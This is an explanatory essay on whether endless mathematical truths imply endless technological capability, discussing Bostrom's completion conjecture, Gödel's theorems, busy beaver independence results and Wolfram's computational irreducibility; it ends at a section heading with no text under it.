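# Does endless mathematical and computational discovery mean endless technological capability?

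## The question and the terms it needs

The inexhaustibility argument is an inference from endless knowledge to endless power. Few writers put it baldly, but something like it stands behind much talk of unlimited progress. It has three steps:

1. There are always new truths to find.
2. New truths give new powers.
3. So there are always new powers to gain.

A power, or capability, is something a civilization can reliably do in the world, such as cure an infection, read an enemy's coded messages or level a city. A fact is something the civilization knows.

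The claim that there are always more mathematical truths to discover is safe. The logician Solomon Feferman gave a simple reason in a letter published in The New York Review of Books in July 2004: whatever axioms mathematicians adopt, they could prove a potential infinity of propositions from them, but at any moment they have proved only finitely many.

The argument from endless discovery to endless technological capability relies on the claim that new truths give new powers. In ordinary speech, this means that some new truths do, as the laws of electromagnetism gave people radio. The argument needs the stronger claim that truths will keep yielding different powers without end. But infinitely many truths could yield only finitely many powers, just as infinitely many whole numbers have only ten possible last digits. Powers may still be endless, but this does not follow from the supply of truths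 being endless.

### Bostrom's conjecture and technological maturity

A rival view holds that a civilization can more or less finish developing technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated this as the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*. He proposed that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will in time obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, choices about research affect when capabilities arrive but not, in the long run, which ones arrive. Even if governments starve a field of money for a century, researchers will later reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding will make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture does not claim that anyone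 will then use the capability.

Bostrom defines "technology" broadly, as the "sum total of instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information". His examples include language, tractors, machine guns, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings. A sorting algorithm is a method for putting a list in order, which is a piece of mathematics. Some mathematics is therefore itself technology under this definition, provided that it is useful for something. So the objection that mathematics is not machinery isn't enough to show that mathematical discoveries don't add to technological capability.

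Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that even an indefinitely long effort would not reach it. Or the only route to some important capability might run through a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues elsewhere. Later, when discussing whether humanity could get stuck on a plateau, he says that a long chain of feasible steps would only delay progress. A real barrier, in his view, would have to be something like an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers could neither build by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts.

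The EA Forum's short reference entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, omits the words "important" and "basic" and states that every capability physics allows will eventually arrive. That version is much harder to believe, because physics allows a loom that weaves only one particular pattern, and there are more possible patterns than there are atoms to make looms from. The word "basic" avoids this problem, because weaving any pattern that fits on the cloth counts as one basic capability, which a programmable loom provides. The word "important" excludes capabilities that nobody would have much reason to want. Both words are vague, though, and a defender of the conjecture could always call a missing capability unimportant after the fact.

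Technological maturity is the state in which a civilization's capabilities are close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved. The definition requires only closeness because small gains might continue forever, and a civilization that needed every one of them would then never reach maturity. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines life at maturity as a "solved world", where human labor is obsolete and human nature entirely malleable. Mathematicians in such a world could still have open problems. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the far future, describes maturity both as society having discovered "essentially everything it could discover" and as its having invented all major technologies. Taken literally, the first description is one that no civilization can meet, for Feferman's reason, but that reason doesn't rule out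 meeting the second.

The conjecture also does not imply maturity on its own. Suppose there were infinitely many important basic capabilities and one arrived every century. Each would eventually arrive, so the conjecture would be true, but the civilization would never have all of them. To infer maturity from the conjecture, one must also assume that the number of capabilities is finite or that the later ones add very little.

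### Four meanings of "endless"

In this debate, people call at least four things endless: true statements, distinct designs, improvement on one fixed measure, and new kinds of capability.

There are endless true mathematical statements, as Euclid's proof about prime numbers shows. If you multiply together any finite list of primes and add one, the result has a prime factor that is not on the list, so there is always another prime to find.

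Distinct designs are endless too. Adding an instruction that does nothing to a computer program produces a different program with the same behavior. Even with a cap on size, the number of possibilities is enormous. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different strings of a thousand bits, or about 10³⁰¹, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) concludes from numbers like these that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long and hard people explore.

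This may not contradict Bostrom, though it sounds as if it does. Nielsen is counting technologies and Bostrom is counting capabilities, and many designs can serve the same end. A civilization could design very few of the possible bridges and still be able to cross every river. The two views conflict only if some design that nobody ever finds would have provided an important capability that no other design provides. Nielsen thinks it matters a great deal which ideas and institutions guide the search, so he may well believe such designs exist.

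Improvement on a fixed measure, such as the load a bridge can carry per tonne of steel or the time a computer takes to sort a million names, is a narrower matter. It can go on forever and still amount to little. A device might capture 1/2 of the available energy in its first version, then 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16 in the next three. Each version improves on the one before, but after the fourth, all later versions together can add at most 1/16 of the available energy. Under this condition, called saturation, further discoveries add less and less to how well the goal is met, and the total still to be gained is limited.

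When most people speak of endless invention, they mean new kinds of capability. Flight and anaesthesia, for example, let people do things they could not do before. New kinds are also the hardest of the four to count, because there is no agreed rule for when two capabilities belong to the same kind.

Discovering a new mathematical fact does not always add a technological capability. Each larger prime number, for example, is a new fact, but none makes a bridge stronger. A bridge's strength depends on its materials, shape and load, and engineers can calculate it with numbers of only a few digits. Primes are useful in encryption, where common systems use primes of about three hundred digits. But there are already more primes of that size than anyone could use up, so proving that a fifty-million-digit number is prime does not improve the supply.

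### Surprise and security

Whether new kinds of capability run out matters for existential security, the condition in which a civilization's risk of destroying itself, or of permanently ruining its prospects, is low and stays low. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds one, but he expects continued research to reach it eventually if it does. The balls include ideas and procedures, so a black ball could in principle be an algorithm.

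If the urn is finite, a civilization that has drawn every ball knows every dangerous technology it could face and can at least plan for them. It may still be unsafe, because some weapon may have no defense, and Bostrom allows that the world could then stay vulnerable permanently.

If inventions never run out, a civilization's chance of survival depends largely on how the danger changes from one invention to the next. Suppose each invention has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal. The civilization then survives a thousand inventions with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%, and five thousand with probability below 1%. Over an endless series, its chance of survival falls to zero. Now suppose the danger halves each time, from 1/1000 to 1/2000 to 1/4000 and so on. These chances add up to 1/500, so the civilization has at least a 99.8% chance of surviving the whole infinite series. The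 figures are hypothetical, but they show that a civilization can keep inventing forever and still be likely to survive if the danger per invention shrinks fast enough.

Nielsen doubts that the surprises will tail off. One of his examples is Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They had treated the lithium-7 in the bomb as inert, but it turned into tritium, a fuel for the explosion, far faster than they expected. He suspects that nature holds other destructive possibilities that nobody has thought of yet, and he argues that any society will have to make itself safe again and again. Forethought describes the opposite prospect, in which upheavals from new technology become rarer as inventors explore more of what is possible, and stop at technological maturity. That would remove one source of danger, but also one of the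 things that have brought down entrenched regimes.

Bostrom and Forethought lean towards completion, as does the economist Robin Hanson, who expects capability to level off. The physicist Freeman Dyson held that science is inexhaustible because mathematics is. Don Fallis (2004) rejected that inference in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram maintains in the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* that there will always be "more to discover". The physicist David Deutsch sees no limit to the growth of knowledge or to what people can do with it.

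### Machines, running time and proof

Logicians and computer scientists have exact results about what is endless and what is not, usually stated for the Turing machine, an idealized computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. At each step, its current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. The machine stops if it reaches a halting state. It would be very slow to use, but it can run any algorithm that an ordinary computer can, so no software can compute something that Turing machines can't.

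Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time by the number of steps it takes, which depends on the size of the input, n. For example, a crude way to sort n names is to compare every name with every other, which takes about n² steps. A faster method, merge sort, splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. It takes about n log n steps, where log n is roughly the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1. For a million names, n² is a trillion and n log n is about twenty million. At a billion steps a second, the crude method takes about 17 minutes and merge sort takes about a fiftieth of a second.

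Computer scientists write these growth rates as O(n²) and O(n log n). A running time T(n) is O(f(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. The notation leaves out the constant c, which is convenient but sometimes misleading. If the better method took 1,000·n log n steps and the crude one exactly n², the crude one would be faster on every list shorter than about 14,000 names. A reduction in the growth rate is called an asymptotic improvement, and it may save time only on inputs larger than any that occur in practice. Exponential growth, 2ⁿ, is far worse than either. With n = 100, a machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years, and adding one to n doubles the time.

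Some computations never finish. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no algorithm gets every case right. If some algorithm H did, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D would then do the opposite, looping for ever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". When given its own text, D would do the reverse of whatever H outputs about it, so H would be wrong about D, and no such H can exist.

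An undecidable problem is a class of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case, though particular cases can still be easy. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* illustrates this with cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. The problem is to determine whether a given pattern will die out, settle into repetition or grow for ever. In one of his examples, running the rule for 36 steps is enough to find out. If another pattern is still growing after a million steps, that shows only that it lasts at least that long.

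A formal theory is a set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a computer can check. Peano arithmetic, or PA, covers the whole numbers. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is strong enough for most ordinary mathematics. ZFC adds the axiom of choice, a principle about making infinitely many selections at once. A statement is independent of a theory if the theory's axioms and rules allow neither a proof nor a refutation of it.

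Such statements must exist because the halting problem is unsolvable. Suppose a theory had no false theorems and proved, for every Turing machine, either that the machine halts or that it doesn't. A computer could then go through all possible proofs in order of length until it found one that settled whether a given machine halts. That procedure would solve the halting problem, so for at least one machine the theory contains no proof either way. This argument proves a version of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. On the mailing list where Fallis wrote, Allen Hazen recommended the argument for students because it avoids the puzzling self-referential sentence in the usual proof. The logician Herbert Enderton replied in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility* (2004) that it only disguises the self-reference.

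## What incompleteness guarantees, and whether it matters in practice

The halting argument establishes that a theory must leave some true statement unproved. Gödel's own proof, which reached a journal in November 1930, constructs a particular one. His two theorems apply to any formal theory T that can express statements about whole numbers, includes the axioms of PA and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. In the modern form that Feferman set out in *The nature and significance of Gödel’s incompleteness theorems* (2006), they are as follows:

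- **First theorem:** some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in T.
- **Second theorem:** the statement that T is consistent has no proof in T.

Gödel began by turning text into numbers. He gave each symbol a code number, then encoded a string of symbols by using their codes as exponents on successive primes and multiplying the results. For example, a string with the codes 3, 1 and 5 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁵, or 75,000. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the string from the number. A proof is a sequence of strings, so it gets a number too, and "n is the number of a proof of statement A" becomes a relation between whole numbers that a computer can check by arithmetic.

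T can therefore express the claim that a given statement has a proof in T. Gödel then built a statement G that is provably equivalent to "G has no proof in T", using a trick much like feeding a program its own text. If T proved G, some actual number would code the proof, and PA is strong enough to check it, so T would also prove that G has a proof. That is equivalent to the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true.

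The second theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside T, which gives a proof in T of "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it can't. The same obstacle prevents a program verifier from proving its own soundness.

Adding G as a new axiom doesn't make the theory complete. The enlarged theory proves G in one line, but it still includes PA and a computer can still check its proofs, so Gödel's construction yields a new statement, G₁, that it can't prove. Adding G₁ leads to G₂, and so on. Even adding the whole infinite list at once doesn't help, because a computer can recognize every axiom on the list, so the theorem applies again. The astrophysicist Jean-Pierre Luminet calls this a moving limit and adds that "a moving limit is not an end" (*Is Science Nearing Its Limits?*, 2008).

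A statement is unprovable only relative to some theory, as the logician Rachael Alvir stresses in Wolchover's *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*. For instance, ZF cannot prove its own consistency, but *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves it in a version of the logic behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This may not reassure anyone who doubts ZF, since they would have to trust a different system instead.

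### Dyson's argument for endless physics

Freeman Dyson applied the first theorem to physics in a May 2004 book review. He argued that the laws of physics are a finite set of rules that includes the rules for doing mathematics, and that the theorem therefore covers them too. He concluded that "physics is inexhaustible too".

Feferman agreed that a physical theory containing arithmetic must leave some statements undecided. But Gödel's theorem guarantees only undecided statements about whole numbers, so the physical laws themselves might still be complete. For example, combining the rules of chess with the axioms of Peano arithmetic gives an incomplete theory, but the undecided statements that Gödel's theorem guarantees are about arithmetic. A computer with enough time could still work out which player, if either, can force a win from any chess position, because there are only finitely many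 positions.

In his reply in The New York Review of Books, Dyson still held that science is inexhaustible, but he gave up his argument from Gödel's theorem and thanked Feferman for explaining why nobody needs the theorem to be convinced of this.

Fallis pointed out that Dyson, in the same review, had insisted that physical theories make testable predictions. Gödel's unprovable statement makes none that would interest a physicist. A more interesting candidate is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns how many real numbers there are and is independent of ZFC. But it involves large and complicated sets of real numbers, and it is unclear what experiment could test it. Fallis expected mathematicians to settle such questions on purely mathematical grounds, if at all.

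Claus Kiefer, also quoted by Wolchover, thinks incompleteness does matter to physics, because current theories place particles and fields on a continuum of points. One of his examples is the undecidable question of whether certain systems of atoms have an "energy gap" above their lowest state. But the known undecidability proofs concern infinitely large lattices, and every real sample is finite. Kiefer's remedy is to suppose that space and time are discrete, which would remove the difficulty without giving anyone a new capability.

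Feferman's more practical objection was that all the mathematics scientists use fits within ZF, and most of it within much weaker theories. He conjectured that a theory that proves no more arithmetical statements than PA would be enough for every scientific application, and thought there was considerable evidence for this. If he is right, the endless series of new axioms begins well beyond the mathematics that science has needed.

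### Independent statements with ordinary content

Gödel's G exists only to be unprovable. Logicians have since looked for independent statements that a mathematician might care about for other reasons.

Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a famous example in 1977. It builds on the fact that any six people at a party include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Frank Ramsey had proved that a large enough party guarantees such a group of any size, and that the same holds for relations among three, four or more people at a time. Paris and Harrington numbered the guests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and required the group to have at least as many members as its lowest number. Guests 4, 7, 9 and 20 would qualify, but guests 5, 7, 9 and 20 would not. A large enough party still guarantees such a group, but PA cannot prove this in general.

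Goodstein sequences, named after Reuben Goodstein, need only school arithmetic. To start one at 4, write 4 in powers of two, as 2². Then change every 2 to a 3, which gives 3³ = 27, and subtract 1 to get 26. In powers of three, 26 is 2×3² + 2×3 + 2. Now change each 3 to a 4, which gives 42, and subtract 1 again. The sequence continues in this way:

| Base | Value | Written in that base |
|---|---|---|
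| 2 | 4 | 2² |
| 3 | 26 | 2×3² + 2×3 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2×4² + 2×4 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2×5² + 2×5 |
| 6 | 83 | 2×6² + 1×6 + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2×7² + 1×7 + 4 |

The values seem to grow without limit, but they eventually fall to zero. The reason lies in the multipliers, ignoring the base: (2,2,2), (2,2,1), (2,2,0), (2,1,5), (2,1,4). Changing the base doesn't change them, and subtracting 1 always moves the list down in dictionary order. The last number sometimes rises, but only when a number to its left drops. The left-hand number can drop only twice, the middle one only finitely often while the left-hand number stays the same, and the last only finitely often while the other two stay the same, so the sequence must end. It takes about 3×2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ steps, a number with more than 121 million digits.

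Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence ends whatever number you start from. With larger starting numbers the exponents change too, so the proof needs Georg Cantor's infinite ordinal numbers in place of the dictionary order. Laurie Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove the general theorem, although it can prove that the sequence ends for any particular starting number, such as 4.

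PA cannot prove either example because certain numbers grow too fast. PA can prove that a computable function has a value for every input only if the function grows slower than a known threshold. The party size required by Paris and Harrington's theorem and the length of Goodstein's sequences both eventually outgrow every function below that threshold. Cheng (2024), in *Some Reflections on the Relationship Between Logical Incompleteness and Concrete Incompleteness*, notes that PA can prove that each of these statements, and several others like them, is equivalent to a claim about PA itself, roughly that whenever PA proves a search will succeed, the search does succeed. These theorems are therefore more closely related to Gödel's statement than they look.

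Harvey Friedman has spent decades looking for finite statements that even ZFC cannot prove. One concerns networks whose points are small sets of fractions and whose links depend only on the order of the fractions. It asserts that every such network contains a collection of unlinked points meeting certain further conditions. Friedman proves such statements using large cardinal axioms, which posit infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

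Logicians dispute whether incompleteness matters to working mathematics. Friedman argues that stronger axioms support more and more natural theorems about concrete objects. Feferman replied in 2006 that none of the known examples had interested mathematicians before logicians looked for them, and that no unsolved problem of prior interest had turned out to be independent even of PA. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, argues that accepting one of Friedman's statements over its negation depends on whether mathematicians can justify the large cardinals.

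The record of famous problems supports Feferman. Some people had guessed that Fermat's Last Theorem was independent of PA, which would have explained three centuries of failure, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Feferman's 2006 examples of unsolved problems included the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of primes. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 mathematicians certified a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge had found with the AI model Claude. The proof is in Lean, whose logic is as strong as ZFC with infinitely many large cardinals of a modest kind, according to *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026). The certificate therefore doesn't show that PA would have been enough, but mathematicians were already using Lean, so the problem did not have to wait for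 a new axiom.

### Small machines that ZF cannot settle

Another way to look for independence is to find the simplest computer program for which ZF cannot determine whether it stops. The usual measure of simplicity is the number of states in a Turing machine that uses two symbols and starts on a blank tape. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any such machine with n states that eventually stops. BB(1) to BB(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. BB(5), the largest that anyone has determined, is 47,176,870.

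BB(6) is far larger. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound that is a tower of powers of ten (10 to the 10 to the 10, and so on). The tower's height is itself such a tower, whose height is a tower of eight tens. To find the exact value, researchers would also have to determine whether a machine called Antihydra ever stops. It starts with the number 8, repeatedly multiplies by 3/2 and rounds down, and stops if the odd results ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Nearly everyone expects it to run for ever, but nobody has proved it. This makes BB(6) hard to find, but it doesn't show that its value is independent of ZF.

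Programmers build a machine that ZF provably cannot show to halt or run for ever by having it search through every proof in ZF and stop if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. The machine runs for ever if ZF is consistent. But proving this in ZF would also prove ZF's own consistency in ZF, which the second theorem rules out. Aaronson explains in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* why such a machine also means that ZF cannot prove the value of a certain busy beaver number. If the machine has n states and ZF could prove the value of BB(n), ZF could also prove that the machine runs for more than BB(n) steps and therefore never stops.

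In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) built the first explicit machine of this general kind, with 7,910 states. It looks for a counterexample to one of Friedman's statements, and it depends on an independence result for which Friedman has not published a proof. Later machines search for a contradiction in set theory directly. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records a fall from 1,919 states, within days of the first machine, to 643 in July 2024 and 432 in August 2025. Four new records followed within eleven days in October 2026: 335, 254, 230 and, on 21 October, 215. The 215-state machine can be described in about half a kilobyte.

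A 192-state machine appeared on 16 November 2026, but it searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, a different set theory, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on the social network Mathstodon. ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent, and therefore that the machine never halts, so the record for ZF remains 215 states. The true threshold is somewhere from 6 to 215. Aaronson once conjectured that it is at most 20, and after the latest jump in the known lower bound for BB(6), he wondered whether it might be 7, 8 or 9.

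These results show that independence can arise in fairly simple programs, but they don't show that anyone is missing a useful program. In principle, knowing a busy beaver number could settle an open conjecture. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a machine that stops only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew the busy beaver number for that many states could run the machine for that many steps and see whether it stopped. But BB(6) is already far more steps than any computer could take, so knowing the even larger number for this machine would not help in practice.

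### What a successful demonstration requires

Suppose someone runs a program on a particular input and it stops with the output 42. The claim that this computation ends with this output is provable even in Robinson arithmetic, a theory so weak that it cannot prove the general law (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). Cheng (2020), in *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, lists its seven axioms. Two of them say how to add: x + 0 = x, and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) means the number after y. They are enough to work out 2 + 2:

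2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

The same method works for any particular sum or product. Using Gödel's coding, we can also express each step of a Turing machine as a relation between particular numbers. You can then prove that a computation ends with a certain output by writing out the whole run and checking each step this way. The proof may be extremely long, but it exists whenever the claim is true.

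So no single demonstration of what a program can do requires a new axiom. If a program recovers the text of an encrypted message, Robinson arithmetic already proves that the program produces that text from that input. Two civilizations could disagree about large cardinals and still get the same result from running the same program on the same data. Even a contradiction in ZF would not change the output. theHigherGeometer went further and remarked that an inconsistency in set theory or even PA would not matter much, because the results that affect "real world" mathematics need only far weaker theories.

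New axioms might still help people find a program that they would otherwise have missed. They are not strictly necessary, since a program is a finite string of symbols and anyone could in principle find it by trying strings in order. But there are far too many strings to try, so in practice it matters where good ideas come from. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen, another of Wolchover's contributors, infers from Gödel's theorems that progress may require new concepts. New concepts don't have to come with new axioms, though. In Feferman's experience, important advances have depended far more on ingenuity with accepted principles than on essentially new ones.

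### Guarantees and shorter proofs

A capability has to be reliable, though, and one successful run doesn't establish that a program will always work. A claim that a program never stops, or never enters a forbidden state, covers infinitely many steps, so no finite run can confirm it. New axioms do help prove some of these claims. If you add the consistency of ZF to ZF as an axiom, the new theory easily proves that the 215-state machine runs for ever.

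Such a guarantee is only as trustworthy as the axiom behind it, and it does not change what the machine does, but people may be willing to rely on a system that they would otherwise leave switched off. The guarantees that engineers need, however, have a time limit. A controller that takes a billion steps a second for a thousand years takes about 3×10¹⁹ steps. If it has a fixed memory and receives a limited amount of input over that period, only finitely many runs are possible. A finite computation could therefore check whether any of them leads to a forbidden state, and if none does, even Robinson arithmetic proves it. But a proof that goes through every case would be far too long for anyone to write or check. For guarantees with a time limit, a new axiom can offer a shorter proof.

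Stronger theories can make some proofs much shorter. Gödel stated in 1936 that moving from a theory of numbers to one that also covers sets of numbers shortens some proofs, and that no computable function limits by how much. In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved a similar result for adding a single new axiom.

Their argument is by contradiction. Let T be a consistent theory that includes PA, and let A be a statement independent of it. Suppose that adding A as an axiom never shortened a proof by more than some computable amount. For any statement B, "A or B" has a proof of a line or two once A is an axiom. So if T alone proves "A or B", it must have a proof below some computable length. A computer could check every proof up to that length and determine whether T proves "A or B". T proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from T together with the denial of A, so the computer could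 determine that too. But no algorithm can do this for every B. So whatever computable limit you choose, the new axiom shortens the proof of some theorem of T by more than that limit.

This argument supplies theorems of the form "A or B", which hardly anyone would want to prove. Goodstein's sequence better shows what stronger principles can do. Writing out the sequence from 4 step by step would take more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe, while the argument from the multipliers fits in a paragraph. But that argument shows only that a calculation will end long after anyone could be there to see it, and nobody can use that to build anything.

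A shorter proof would give a civilization a new capability only if the theorem were useful, every proof from the old axioms were too long to find, and people were unwilling to act on the theorem without a proof. The first two conditions could logically hold together, but no such case is known. The third often fails, because engineers can test a method and use it while its justification is still a conjecture. For example, an algorithm whose guarantee depends on the Riemann hypothesis runs equally well whether or not the hypothesis has been proved.

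## Computational irreducibility and the claim that invention never ends

Wolfram's case for endless invention starts from computational irreducibility rather than from missing axioms. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it. Planetary motion, at least in its textbook form, lacks this property. As Wolfram notes in *Some Modern Perspectives on the Quest for Ultimate Knowledge*, we can find where an idealized Earth will be a million years from now by putting a number into a formula, without tracing a million orbits.

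His best-known candidate for irreducibility is rule 30, a cellular automaton whose cells are black (1) or white (0). The color of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbors:

| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The eight results, 00011110, are the number 30 in binary. If you start with one black cell in an endless white row, the rule produces these rows:

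| Row | Cells | Center cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |

The center cell of row 3, for example, has 1, 0 and 0 above it, so it is black.

The center column of Rule 30 looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* reports that 500,025,038 of the column's first billion cells are black. A shortcut would compute the center cell of row n with far less work than filling in the rows above it, which takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for row one million.

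Wolfram offered the prizes in 2019 for settling whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps. All three questions were still open in September 2026. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a finite-state machine that reads n in binary, last digit first, and outputs the center cell would need at least 8,191 states, which excludes one sort of very simple shortcut. But the irreducibility of rule 30 remains a conjecture. Even a proof that n steps are necessary would still allow a much faster method than running the rule directly, which takes about n² steps.

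### From irreducible systems to endless inventions

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Almost every system whose behavior isn't obviously simple can do computations as sophisticated as any other system's, brains and computers included. He calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence.
2. Nobody can therefore build a predictor sophisticated enough to outrun such systems in general, so they are irreducible.
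3. Every irreducible system still contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can predict without running the whole system.
4. Science and technology advance by finding these pockets, so "there'll always be inventions and discoveries to be made".

The Principle of Computational Equivalence is a hypothesis that Wolfram drew from surveys of small programs. Mathematicians can prove something narrower, that no single method can predict every program's output faster than the program produces it. Suppose a predictor P could find any program's output in a tenth of the time the program takes. As in Turing's proof about halting, we can write a program D that runs P on D's own text and outputs something different from P's answer. If D stops running P after a million steps, D takes at most a few million steps in total, so P should answer before the cutoff,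 and D will then output something else. Every such predictor therefore fails on some program, but this doesn't prove that rule 30, the weather or any other particular system is irreducible.

The claim about infinitely many pockets is easy to prove for rule 30. If we count cells from the left edge of the pattern, then from row 2 onwards the first two are always black and the third is always white. The fourth is white in even rows and black in odd rows, so we know it is black in row 1,000,001 without computing the rows before it. Every other position also settles into a cycle. The new color at any position depends only on the previous colors at that position and the two to its left, so once those two repeat in a fixed cycle, the third must eventually do so as well.

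There are infinitely many positions and therefore infinitely many pockets, but together they don't provide a shortcut to the center column. The center cell of row n is cell n + 1 from the edge, so each row needs a cycle that earlier rows didn't need. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) points out that finding each cycle takes separate work.

A pocket need not be an invention either. One of Wolfram's own examples is that the leftmost cell of some pattern will always be black, which gives nobody a new capability. Rule 30 did become a technology. For many years it generated the random integers in Mathematica, Wolfram's mathematical software, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on a website about unsolved problems. But it is useful for this because nobody has found a pocket that covers its center column. Once a computer has one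 good source of random-looking numbers, a second adds little.

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram gives a better reason to expect new powers. He observes that people often can't imagine a purpose until they have seen something that achieves it, and that much of today's technology imitates features first noticed in living things or physical systems. If so, anyone who judges discoveries only by present goals will underrate them. Exploring simple programs will therefore probably turn up some new kinds of capability. But this doesn't show that the supply is endless, because all but finitely many of the pockets of reducibility could still add no new capability, like the fourth cell of rule 30.

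Wolfram himself raises a related difficulty when he asks, "What if nobody cares?" There may always be more computations to do, but machines might already have automated everything that people want. He replies that people can find new uses for things, as they did with silicon, which was just part of a rock until they started making microprocessors. He also argues that irreducible processes will keep disturbing whatever people want to preserve, so people will have to go beyond the automation they already have, as happened when connecting computers created security problems.

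However, a new disturbance doesn't always require a new capability. Nobody can forecast the weather months ahead, but a house with heating and cooling stays comfortable. Manufacturers keep changing the flu vaccine as the virus evolves, which takes new designs but not a new kind of medicine.

Wolfram also claims that, whatever the "fitness criterion", there will always be a way to do better. This is true of his example, how long a program runs before it halts, as long as programs can keep getting longer. But it is false for criteria that have a maximum. An engine can't turn more than 100% of a fuel's energy into work, and a perfect tic-tac-toe player already never loses.

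### Predicting only the coarse features

People rarely need to predict a system in full detail. An engine designer needs to know the pressure of the gas, not the path of each molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how much leaving out detail helps in predicting the 256 automata of rule 30's type, one for each way of filling in the table of eight results. They divided the cells into blocks, discarded detail by sorting the possible blocks into a smaller number of classes, and looked for a new automaton that predicts the later classes from the earlier ones without error.

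Rule 146, for instance, produces a seemingly random pattern. But if we divide the cells into blocks of three and record only whether each block is fully black, the records follow rule 128. Under that rule, a block stays fully black only if both its neighbors were also fully black. A fully black region therefore loses one block at each end every three steps. We can predict that a region of 100 blocks will disappear after 150 steps without tracking the disorder around it.

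Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 automata. Many of the automata were simple to begin with, and some of the coarse versions are as complicated as the originals, so they did not make 240 complex systems predictable.

Sometimes a coarse prediction is correct but uninformative. Rule 110 can run any algorithm, and Israeli and Goldenfeld describe it as the only one of the 256 elementary cellular automata that anyone has proved irreducible. They made it predictable by recording only whether each block of five cells was 01010. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so the answer is always no after the starting state. They found no coarse prediction for 16 other rules, including rule 30, and didn't know whether more computing power would have helped.

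So a process can be irreducible in detail and still predictable in the respects that people care about. But we can't tell from the count of 240 how often this happens in useful cases, because that depends on the particular systems.

### Undecidable questions about physical systems

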